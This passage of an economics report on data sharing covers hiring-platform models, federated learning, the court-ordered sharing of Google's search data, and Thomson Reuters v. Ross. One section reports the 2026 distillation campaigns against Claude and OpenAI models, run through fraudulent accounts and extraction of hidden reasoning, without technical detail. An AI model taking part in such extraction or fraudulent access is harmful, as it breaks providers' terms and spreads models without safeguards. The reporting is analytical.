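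*S*σ² / (1 + (1/*S* − 1)/*n*)

where σ² is the variance of spending. Suppose a large firm has 10,000 records and a measurement that explains 10 per cent of the variation. It removes 9.99 per cent of its uncertainty, almost all that the measurement allows. A rival with only 1,000 records but a better algorithm that raises *S* to 11 per cent removes 10.9 per cent, and so predicts better than the large firm.

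In this model, data and algorithms make each other more valuable only when data is scarce. At *S* = 0.1, a better algorithm raises the value of an extra record if the firm has fewer than about 170 records and lowers it if the firm has more. Colla Rizzi concludes that requiring large firms to share data would do the most good in young industries, and that support for better algorithms may do more in mature ones.

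The formula describes a firm learning one relationship, for which 10,000 records are plenty. A search engine has to learn which page best answers each of millions of queries, and Cliqz saw most of those queries only about once a week. Like the drug companies in MELLODDY, a search engine can have a lot of data in total but too little for most of its tasks.

A lead in data can also persist despite diminishing returns. On Allcott and colleagues' curve, the gain from one more search shrinks quickly, but the gain from each tenfold increase in searches does not. A search engine with 10,000 past searches for a query is therefore at least as far ahead of a rival with 1,000 as an engine with 100 is ahead of a rival with ten. The smaller firm catches up only if its share of the data grows. Cliqz's ratings for common queries did level off, but that may be because raters using a seven-point scale can't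 detect a difference of one or two percentage points in click-through rates.

The number of searches alone may also understate a large search engine's advantage. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo's search records that results for a query improved faster with additional searches when Yahoo knew more about the people searching. A click is more informative if the search engine can tell what kind of user made it. In an earlier version, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), they concluded that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with the same number of users. If so, a rival that receives only anonymous click records would learn less from them than the original owner did.

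The evidence on personal histories is mixed, though. Lei and colleagues cite a study by Chiou and Tucker, who found no change in users' clicks when Yahoo and Microsoft reduced the time they kept individual-level data to 90 days.

Klein and colleagues use Bing to test whether a better algorithm can overcome a data disadvantage. Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, which they regard as a very large investment in Bing's algorithm, and market shares had hardly moved by September 2024. They take this as a sign that a better algorithm is not enough. But if Allcott and colleagues are right that most people never compare search engines, a large improvement in Bing's data might have had just as little effect, so market shares are a poor measure of what data is worth when customers don't notice quality.

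### Three employers with nothing to teach each other

When two firms' tasks are unrelated, the theory predicts that neither firm's data will help the other. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, found such a case at a hiring platform in Mexico. Its clients include a consumer goods company that hires warehouse workers and drivers, a coffeehouse chain, and a retailer of clothing and other goods. All three lose many new workers within 90 days and want to predict who will stay. A WhatsApp chatbot asks applicants to all three the same 42 questions about traits such as diligence, emotional control and willingness to follow rules.

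The researchers trained a separate model for each firm, using the answers of 8,119 workers hired before the firms began screening with the questionnaire. They then tested each model at all three firms. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model trained on | Tested at firm A (consumer goods) | Tested at firm B (coffeehouses) | Tested at firm C (retail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's workers | 0.855 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
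| Firm B's workers | 0.485 | 0.891 | 0.473 |
| Firm C's workers | 0.494 | 0.514 | 0.914 |

Each model worked well at its own firm and was useless at the others. When the models ranked 172,242 later applications, the correlations between the firms' rankings were slightly negative, between −0.07 and −0.11. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because two models trained on separate halves of one firm's workers agreed far more, though still only moderately, with correlations of about 0.4. Alidaee and colleagues didn't train a model on the pooled data, but with ρ this close to zero, the formula for effective samples implies that pooling would barely change the accuracy of each firm's predictions.

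Alidaee and colleagues argue that the firms' data still creates an externality, which they call a *model comparison externality*. Suppose firm A's model gives an applicant a 40 per cent chance of staying at A, and firm B's model gives the same applicant a 65 per cent chance of staying at B. A platform that holds both models can see that the applicant would probably do better at B, which neither firm could learn from its own records. The gain comes from a better decision about where the applicant should work. There is no spillover, because neither firm's data improves the other's model.

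The comparison can help a firm recruit people whom it values more than its competitors do. For example, among applicants with middling scores for emotional control, a higher score went with better retention at the retailer than at the coffeehouse chain, by 8 to 10 percentage points. The comparison can also help a government decide how to spend money on employment. If every firm's model gives an applicant a low score, training may help, but if the scores differ widely, a job-matching service may be more useful. Both uses require that the firms use the same questionnaire and that someone can run all of their models on the same applicants.

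On average, the highest of an applicant's three predicted chances of staying was 21.8 percentage points above the prediction for the firm they had applied to. Some firms keep more of their workers whoever they hire, and removing that difference reduced the gap to 15.1 points. The gap was largest for the applicants with the best overall scores.

These figures probably overstate how much redirecting applicants would help. The highest of three uncertain predictions tends to be too high, so some of the gap would appear even if the firms were identical. No applicants were redirected, and the researchers say that only an experiment could show whether redirected workers would stay longer.

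The high scores along the table's diagonal should also be read with some caution. A simple logistic regression on the same answers scored only between 0.53 and 0.58. Alidaee and colleagues attribute the difference to complicated patterns that the simple model can't represent. But they split the records into training and test sets by application, so if some workers appear more than once, a flexible model could score well by recognising them. That would inflate the scores within each firm and leave those between firms near chance.

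### Advertising, lending and public records

In advertising, other firms' data improves predictions. Meta can combine what people do on Facebook and Instagram with what they do elsewhere, such as on advertisers' websites. Alidaee and colleagues use this kind of platform as their example of pooling that works, because combining many clients' data makes the estimates for each client more precise. According to Lei and colleagues, a field experiment by Wernerfelt and others found that losing the data from outside Meta raised advertisers' cost of winning a customer. The outside data includes activity on an advertiser's own website, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from other advertisers.

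Lei and colleagues also cite a study of car loans by Chan and others, in which lenders got access to employer-verified employment records through Equifax, a credit bureau. Both the lenders and the borrowers benefited. Like a drug company's assays or a search engine's clicks, the records already existed for another purpose.

Governments release or share data too, and firms that have little of their own can benefit most. When NASA's Landsat satellite images became available to the public, mining companies, especially new entrants, discovered more gold. In China, companies with access to government surveillance video developed more facial recognition technology. But more data doesn't always lead to better decisions. Small investors who could get detailed share prices through a Yahoo Finance service traded too much and did worse as a result.

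### Why organisations seldom train together

Joint training between organisations is rare, even though another organisation's data is often useful. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, asked 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance, why. Only four worked for organisations that own the data, ten worked for companies or groups that provide the software and coordination, and seven were researchers. The sample included no one from organisations that had never considered joint training, so the study is better evidence of why projects stall than of why most never start.

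Many of the obstacles had little to do with machine learning. Some organisations had never heard of federated learning, and some still kept their data in Excel spreadsheets. Partners used different names for the same information and had to agree on a common format before training could begin. Privacy laws differ between countries, states and provinces, and each organisation's lawyers had to approve the plan. In one finance project, the researchers were keener on the result than the company was, and the project failed.

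The interviews also support the theory of free-riding on one point. Several people said that partners with the least or worst data tend to gain the most from a shared model, and that larger partners consider this unfair. Networks therefore form mainly between organisations of similar size, and they usually require roughly equal contributions and give everyone the same model. This resembles the one-for-one exchange that Hakim and colleagues studied, except that the networks tend to leave out smaller organisations, which would benefit most from others' data, instead of giving them a smaller share.

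Economists and computer scientists have designed many ways to measure each partner's contribution and reward it accordingly, but Kuo and colleagues found that the networks don't use them. In the one real case that came up, academic researchers estimated the contributions separately from the partners' own system. Partners rely instead on contracts that specify what data each must supply, who may use the model and what happens if someone breaks the rules. A trusted coordinator usually runs the training, and in one case the partners preferred not to deal with each other at all.

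This solution is cheaper than the theory suggests partners need, but it works only for groups small enough to negotiate. Each new network has to settle its standards from scratch, and a contract can't easily cover what firms fear most, that a rival will use the joint model to take their customers. Interviewees expected collaboration to be easier where the partners hold different kinds of data and don't compete, or where two small firms face a much larger third one. One researcher thought the first major project in finance would have to come from two large banks, because a small company has neither the data nor the influence to start one.

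## A case of compulsory sharing: Google's search data

Firms seldom volunteer data that a rival would use to take their customers. In 2025 and 2026, a federal court in Washington and the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to give competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, records of what people search for and which results they click. Recipients pay roughly what it costs Google to prepare and send the data, regardless of how much it improves their products. The orders deliberately create a data externality that Google had prevented by keeping its records to itself.

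### Why an American court ordered sharing

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. For more than a decade it had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it their exclusive default search engine. American law requires a remedy to take away the "fruits" of a violation, and in the remedies decision of 2 September 2025, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), Mehta counted Google's data among them.

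About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. Mehta concluded that the contracts had strengthened a loop in which more queries improved the results and better results attracted more users, who entered more queries.

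Nobody knows how much of the data Google owed to the contracts. Its market share was already 80 per cent in 2009 and rose to 89 per cent by 2020, and Mehta accepted that good engineering and shrewd decisions explained part of its success. Google argued that he had to work out what portion it had gained illegally before taking that portion away, but he found no precedent that required this.

### What Google must share in the United States

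Mehta signed the court's *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) on 5 December 2025. It runs for six years from February 2026 and covers two kinds of data. The first describes Google's *index*, the database of web pages from which a search engine picks its results. For every page, Google must supply the address, a marker for duplicates, the times it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device.

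Rivals get this list once, around the time they qualify. It does not include the contents of the pages, so they still have to visit each page, copy it and process the text. The list does show them where to find obscure pages. Witnesses had described an "80-20 problem", in which a new search engine with enough capital can fairly soon build an index that answers 80 per cent of queries, but needs hard-to-find pages like these to answer the other 20 per cent.

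The second kind is user data, which Google must share from the records behind two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue is a huge log of queries and what users did with the results. RankEmbed is an AI model that can find the right pages even when a query leaves out some of the relevant words, and it especially improved Google's answers to rare queries. Google must provide these records at least twice, and the court will decide how many more times. Before Google shares anything, the government and a five-member technical committee must choose privacy safeguards, which Google then has up to six months to put in place.

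Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained language models. The judgment also defines user data as what a search engine collects automatically from people's devices. That seems to exclude the scores that human raters give to search results, which RankEmbed also depends on.

Any current or potential provider of a search engine, search advertising or a general question-answering AI product in the US can apply for the data. Applicants must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete, and they must requalify every year. The government called the yearly check red tape, but Mehta sided with Google on it in the *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that accompanied the judgment. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. Recipients pay *marginal cost*, the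 extra expense of supplying one more copy. They can't sell or pass on the data without permission, and may use it only for those three kinds of product.

Google must also license its live search results to the same firms for five years, so that they have something to offer while they build their own systems. In the first year, Google's results can answer at most 40 per cent of a firm's US queries, and the limit then falls. A falling limit might help the firms learn, since the smaller company in the Chinese experiment with search suggestions seems to have learned more slowly while it relied on the market leader. Mehta declined to price the results at marginal cost because that would discourage other companies from selling search results. Google must offer the firms terms no worse than its other customers get.

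### What the judge refused

The government had asked for much more. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because the evidence didn't tie Google's dominance closely enough to its illegal conduct to justify such a drastic step. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, though not for exclusivity. Phone makers and browser developers depend on these payments, which totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. He added that allowing the payments made data sharing more necessary, since rivals that can't outbid Google have to win by offering a better product.

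The judge tried to limit the data remedies to data that Google had because of its volume of searches. He left out the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about five billion people, places and things, because Google doesn't derive it directly from user data. He left out advertising data for lack of evidence that sharing it would increase competition. The government also wanted any user data used to train Google's Gemini AI models, but there was little evidence that Google had trained them on such data. Google had considered using search clicks in the first stage of Gemini's training and decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost.

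Mehta also ordered a single snapshot of index data instead of the regular supply the government wanted. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, warned that weakening a technical remedy can make it ineffective, and thought this had happened to the remedies for both kinds of data. It estimates that Google's index is at least ten times the size of its closest rival's. A snapshot loses value as the web changes, though a list of obscure pages probably goes out of date more slowly than a list of news stories.

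### How the decision treats free-riding

Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, testified that regular disclosures for up to ten years would weaken Google's reason to innovate, because it would no longer keep the returns for itself. This is the underinvestment argument from game theory. The government's expert, Tasneem Chipty, accepted that free-riding was a problem but thought competition would outweigh it, because better rivals would force Google to keep improving and would still have to invest to stand out from Google.

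Mehta took Murphy's concern seriously and noted that it was a key reason why an appeals court had decided against wider disclosure of Microsoft's technology in 2004. He still thought Google had exaggerated it. Search advertising is Google's main source of revenue, and competition in AI would force it to keep investing in search, since chatbots rely on fresh web pages for accurate answers. He also reduced the risk by limiting the number of disclosures and leaving out Google's ranking technology.

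The design of the order is a stronger answer to Murphy than the AI race, which may end before the judgment does. A single snapshot of the index shares the results of work Google has already done, so it can't reduce that work, although it might lead other firms to expect similar orders. Clicks are a by-product of running a search engine. Google needs queries to sell advertising and would record them anyway, whereas the hospitals in the blood-pressure example paid for every reading. Sharing is more likely to affect what Google spends on improving its results, and that spending also makes the clicks informative.

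### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing and licensing requirements during the appeal. He refused on 7 May because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), but Google can ask again.

The enforcers have also appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' argument that, unless Google is banned from paying to be the default search engine, it can use profits from its past violations to buy future defaults. Google replied in October that it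 had broken no law, because competition on the merits is always legal (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026. The monopoly finding and all the remedies were therefore still open to reversal at the start of that month.

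### What Google must share in Europe

The European order rests on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, and doesn't depend on any finding that Google broke the law. Since March 2024 the Act has required Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Hardly anyone took up the offer. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, explains that Google's version removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots. On 16 July 2026, after two years of talks, the Commission set out in detail what Google must do.

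The data covers both free and paid results, and includes people's queries, their language and type of device, the links they saw, the position of each link on the page and what they did with it. Google must supply the data continuously and, where technically feasible, as quickly as it uses the data itself, except that each record must be at least seven days old. Each recipient can get the data for up to five years, and Google's duty lasts for as long as the EU designates it as a platform the law covers.

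The Commission's method keeps many of the rare queries, which small search engines need most. Google first removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link two queries to the same person. It then deletes any record whose query is unusually long or contains a rare term, such as a full name, a password or a street address. Finally, it makes details less precise and deletes further queries until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95 per cent of users, the group has at least 29,000 people. A query such as "can rabbits eat cold porridge" should remain in the shared data even if only one person typed it, because all its words are common.

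The safeguards still remove some of the most valuable information. Mehta had found that Google's advantage was greatest on rare, local and fresh queries. The European rules delete rare words, make locations less precise and delay the data by a week. The data will probably help most with unusual questions that use common words and have answers that don't change from day to day.

A chatbot that offers search can apply on the same terms as a traditional search engine. Applicants need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year, so a start-up must attract users before it can get data that would help it attract more. Applicants must also have run a search service in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A five-year-old company that added search last year seems to fit neither category. Recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose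 AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. They must pass an independent audit before receiving any data, another within six months and then one every year.

Google can charge what it costs to prepare, store and send the data, plus a return on the capital this requires. In exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is very large, Google can add a margin no higher than that of its own search business. Small and medium-sized firms never pay this margin. The recipients split the shared costs, so each pays more if few sign up.

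DuckDuckGo objects that nobody audits the cost figures Google reports. Google must submit its cost items and estimates to the Commission, but the Commission's description of the system mentions independent audits only for the recipients. A firm that recovers its reported costs from its rivals has little reason to keep them low. If Google reported €20 million in shared costs and four firms signed up, each would owe €5 million. Microsoft could easily pay that, but a small search engine might not be able to.

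Under the timetable, Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset and until January 2027 to make its final price offer, at which point sharing can start. Google challenged the decision in court in September 2026. Under EU law, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless a judge orders it.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Remedy for an illegal monopoly | Standing duty on a designated platform |
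| Index data | One snapshot, without page contents | Not covered |
| User data | Records behind two systems, at least twice | Continuous supply, at least seven days old |
| AI chatbots | Eligible | Eligible if they offer search, but can't train general-purpose models on the data |
| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a return on capital |
| Duration | Six years | Up to five years for each recipient |

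### Privacy and copying

The best argument against both orders is that people type things into a search box that they would tell nobody, and no court can recall a leaked dataset. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Google told Mehta disclosure could threaten users' privacy and harm advertisers. Mehta wrote that the data would probably contain highly sensitive information even after the safeguards, which is one reason he banned resale.

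The Commission argues that its technical steps and contracts together reduce the risk of identifying a user to an insignificant level. It will review the rules every two years and can reopen the decision if new tests show a weakness. But it accepts that the data will still contain personal information about the people users search for. Its example is a query about the footballer Kylian Mbappé, whose name stays in the data. These people lose privacy through someone else's record, as people do in the models of data markets, although data protection law still applies to the recipients.

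Google's own method protected privacy better but made the data almost useless to rivals. Google's privacy argument therefore also serves its commercial interest, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

Copying is harder to prevent than either order suggests. The European records show which pages Google listed for each query and how it ranked them, so they contain the results of Google's engineering even though Google keeps the algorithm. A rival could train its own system to reproduce those rankings, which would be a form of distillation. The ban on systematic copying will be difficult to enforce because a rival's results can also move closer to Google's through honest learning, as may have happened at Cliqz.

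### Scale and investment

The authorities' best argument is that newcomers can't solve their problem with money alone. A well-funded company can hire engineers and build an index, but it gets queries only from users, and users come only if the results are already good. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supports the European measures as a way to lower this barrier and as a model for other countries. Google also keeps the data it shares.

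The Commission goes too far when it says Google will keep all its incentives to innovate. If sharing works, rivals will win customers Google would otherwise have kept, so improving its search engine will earn Google somewhat less. The Commission is more careful about the recipients' incentives, and says the five-year limit and the seven-day delay are meant to make them develop their own technology.

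Both the authorities and Google may be overestimating the effect of sharing the data. If Allcott and colleagues are right that Google's data would do little for Bing, the orders will disappoint the authorities, and Google will have little reason to cut its investment. The effect could be larger for a chatbot or a small search engine that starts with far less data than Bing.

### How to tell after 2027 whether it worked

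Blind ratings of search results, like those that Klein and colleagues collected, would be a better test than market shares. Each recipient could run two versions of its search engine, one trained with Google's data and one without, and compare them on rare queries. Researchers could also test the data without their cooperation, because the European safeguards have Google delete queries above a certain length. If the data helps, recipients' results should improve more for queries just below the limit than for those just above it. Take-up is also evidence, since firms that pay for the data, pass the audits and renew presumably find it useful.

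To see whether recipients are free-riding, regulators could track how many pages each one crawls, how many engineers it employs on search and what share of queries it answers from its own index. The American judgment already requires audits of how often recipients use Google's live results. Recipients that stay close to the limit every year as it falls are probably doing no more than they have to. A fall in a recipient's spending isn't necessarily a bad sign, because some of the work it drops may be work that Google has already done and nobody needs to repeat, like most of the readings that the two hospitals stopped taking at ρ = 0.9. Regulators will learn more when a recipient's five years end. If its results get much worse when the data stops, it hasn't built a replacement.

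The effect on Google's investment will be the hardest to judge. Google improves its search engine for the whole world at once, so there is no unaffected version to compare with, and competition in AI could increase its spending by more than data sharing reduced it. Regulators could look for narrower changes, such as Google recording less detail about searches in Europe than elsewhere, or introducing new search features there later. Less detailed records would be the clearer sign that data sharing had an effect, because Google might delay features for other legal reasons.

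The American appeal might provide a further test. If the court strikes down data sharing while the European order stands, recipients will get European clicks but not American ones. Their results should then improve faster in Europe, especially in languages that few Americans use, and the gap would roughly measure how much Google's data helps them.

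## Cases of rivals training on a competitor's product

Google could keep its click records from rivals until two authorities ordered it to share them. Many firms have less control because their products reveal much of what their data made possible. For example, a legal publisher sells its editors' summaries of court rulings, and an AI laboratory sells its model's answers. A rival can buy either and train on it. A trained model can retain most of the value of its data for a task, so the rival gets much of that value without seeing the data.

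Training on a competitor's product cuts the return on the competitor's original investment by shortening the time before rivals can sell the same thing. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million on giving its model a new skill, and earns $40 million a month from it until a rival catches up. It needs seven and a half months without a rival to break even. If rivals starting from scratch would take a year, the laboratory makes $180 million. If one of them can train on the model's answers and catch up in five months, the laboratory loses $100 million, and if it expects this, it won't invest. Customers gain from the cheaper copy, so this is the same conflict Arrow described for inventions, between letting people use them widely and preserving the incentive to create them.

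### The accusations of 2026

Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a firm distils a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of sale.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic, which doesn't sell its Claude models in China, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

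| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Main skills sought | Rough price at ordinary rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | $11,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools | $255,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | $975,000 |

The last column gives illustrative costs. Laboratories charge by the *token*, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The column assumes 5,000 tokens per answer at $15 per million, Anthropic's price at the time for answers from its mid-range model. The real bills could have been several times higher or lower, but they would still be tiny compared with the cost of developing such a model.

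The copying firms paid a price that covers only computing and ordinary use. A customer who trains a competing model on an answer pays the same as one who just reads it, and the part of the answer's value that this price leaves out is the data externality. Anthropic can't easily tell its customers apart when they sign up, so it is in much the same position as the stock analyst who must charge large and small investors the same price.

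The three laboratories targeted the skills in which Claude was furthest ahead. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits with diminishing returns, since a firm gains most where its own model is weakest.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in September. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, it described an effort, first seen in early July, to obtain its models' *protected reasoning*, the working that a model does before it answers and that customers don't normally see. The reasoning was extracted through the product itself, without breaking into OpenAI's databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Ruberry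 (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, placed the accusation in the context of rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

The American government has taken the laboratories' side. In an April 2026 memorandum, cited by the think tank CNAS (2026), the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate copying on an industrial scale. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms in a joint advisory, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of these firms' strategy.

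### Turning away a paying customer

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The figure is for reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Cutting data by 90 per cent can reduce its value by much less. In the blood-pressure model at ρ = 0.9, cutting another hospital's readings from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces their value from 405 effective samples to 279, a loss of less than a third. Cutting them from 1,000 to 100 removes about three quarters of their value. How much the safeguards hurt a distiller therefore depends on how much data it was taking beforehand and what it had already stored. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

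Anthropic's safeguards against distillation cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, because distillers are paying customers (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Anthropic also warned that its efforts could have no effect if the distillers moved to a less protected model.

Laboratories can have a strong incentive to keep selling to distillers. Suppose three laboratories have equally good models, and a distiller will pay $10 million for answers from any one of them. Its copy will then cost each laboratory $6 million in lost customers, whichever model it learned from. A laboratory that sells gains $4 million overall, while one that refuses loses $6 million if another sells. Each does better by selling, but the sale leaves the three together $8 million worse off. Refusing makes more sense for a laboratory with a clear lead, because the distiller then has to settle for worse answers elsewhere.

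Anthropic's other stated reason for acting is that copied models reach the public without safeguards that match their abilities, which could help people misuse them in biology or cyberattacks. The seller's lost profit doesn't measure that harm, which would fall on people other than the seller and the buyer.

### The replies

DeepSeek responded to an early version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the paper on its reasoning model R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning produced by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the underlying model, V3, had trained on web pages that include many answers written by OpenAI's models, and so might have learned from them indirectly. The Chinese government rejects the American accusations as groundless and describes them as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.

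Western critics complain instead that the laboratories built their own models from books, articles and code that other people wrote, mostly without paying. In its report on Anthropic's February accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of their books.

The laboratories can fairly answer that reading a public web page is different conduct from opening false accounts and breaking a contract. The distinction matters less to the economic argument, because if copying a model discourages people from building the next one, copying a reference book should discourage people from writing the next one. A laboratory that wants payment in one case and not in the other needs to show that the harm differs. It sometimes does, since a distilled coding model competes directly with the model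 it learned from, whereas few people would ask a chatbot for a substitute for a particular novel. The difference is much smaller for a legal encyclopaedia or a news site.

### How much the copying contributed

The laboratories' reports are evidence of what left their own systems, including the number, timing and subject of the exchanges. If the attribution is right, they also show that the accused firms wanted the data enough to take risks for it. They can't show what a firm did with the data afterwards, and some of it may not have been used for training. The three agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work.

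Anthropic also has a policy interest in the matter. It favours limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because copying models at scale also requires chips. It says it attributed the distillation campaigns with high confidence, partly with help from other companies that saw the same activity, but outsiders can't examine most of that evidence.

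The government's advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't establish how DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1. The agencies make a stronger point when they object that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of its data.

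Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested distillation by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but the models hardly improved on tests of skills that the copied answers didn't cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge.

Reasoning models have changed that picture, and the clearest demonstration is in DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized open model from Alibaba by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from which attempts succeed. The model then solved 47 per cent of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same kind on answers from R1, that model solved 73 per cent. The answers came from a set of about 800,000, which is more than Anthropic says DeepSeek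 took from Claude but far less than it says Moonshot or MiniMax took, so the amounts it alleges for those two are large enough to matter. The paper adds that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the best existing models probably takes stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The student model was also much smaller than its teacher, so a firm with a model nearly as good as Claude should expect to gain less.

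In Anthropic's own test, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a benchmark of real software problems, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent, 许 reports. The 8.6-point difference measures the value of the more detailed data. Measuring the total gain from copying would also require the model's score before it learned anything from Claude.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's reasoning, but thought that other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its method worked well enough without it. There is good evidence that distillation can save a follower a lot of time and money, but much weaker evidence that it is the core of six companies' success, and that evidence comes almost entirely from their competitors and a rival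 government.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Courts have said more about a simpler case, in which the copied product was a set of notes written by people. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's online legal research service, publishes court opinions with *headnotes*, in which its editors briefly summarise each legal point. Clicking a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

In machine learning terms, a headnote with its link is a labelled example that pairs a question with the right passage. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from opinions. Thomson Reuters wouldn't license its material to a competitor. ROSS then paid a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos, many of them with questions based on headnotes. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence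 Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the passages marked as the best answers were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. Both companies were teaching a system to find the law that answers a question, so ρ was close to 1.

ROSS priced its service in line with Westlaw's, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some law firms. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

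The legal question was whether the copying was *fair use*, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this the first American appeals ruling on training AI with copyrighted material.

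ROSS argued that it had put the headnotes to a new use, since its customers never saw them. The court found that training was only a step towards a product with the same purpose as Westlaw and, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), called the use "minimally transformative at best". ROSS also pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but that didn't help, because it already had some ten million free court opinions from which it could have written its own questions. It had used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court held that ease doesn't justify copying.

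The two courts treated the harm to Thomson Reuters somewhat differently. By Brinsa's account, the appeals court relied on the fact that ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market, which is business stealing. In the lower court, Bibas had also held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained at the time. That harm is closer to a data externality, in the sense of an unpaid improvement in someone else's model. Counting it can be circular, because a market for training data exists only if the law makes people pay. One answer, which the law firm Sterne Kessler gave before the appeal ruling, is that ROSS was refused a licence and then paid somebody else for the material, so the data had a price.

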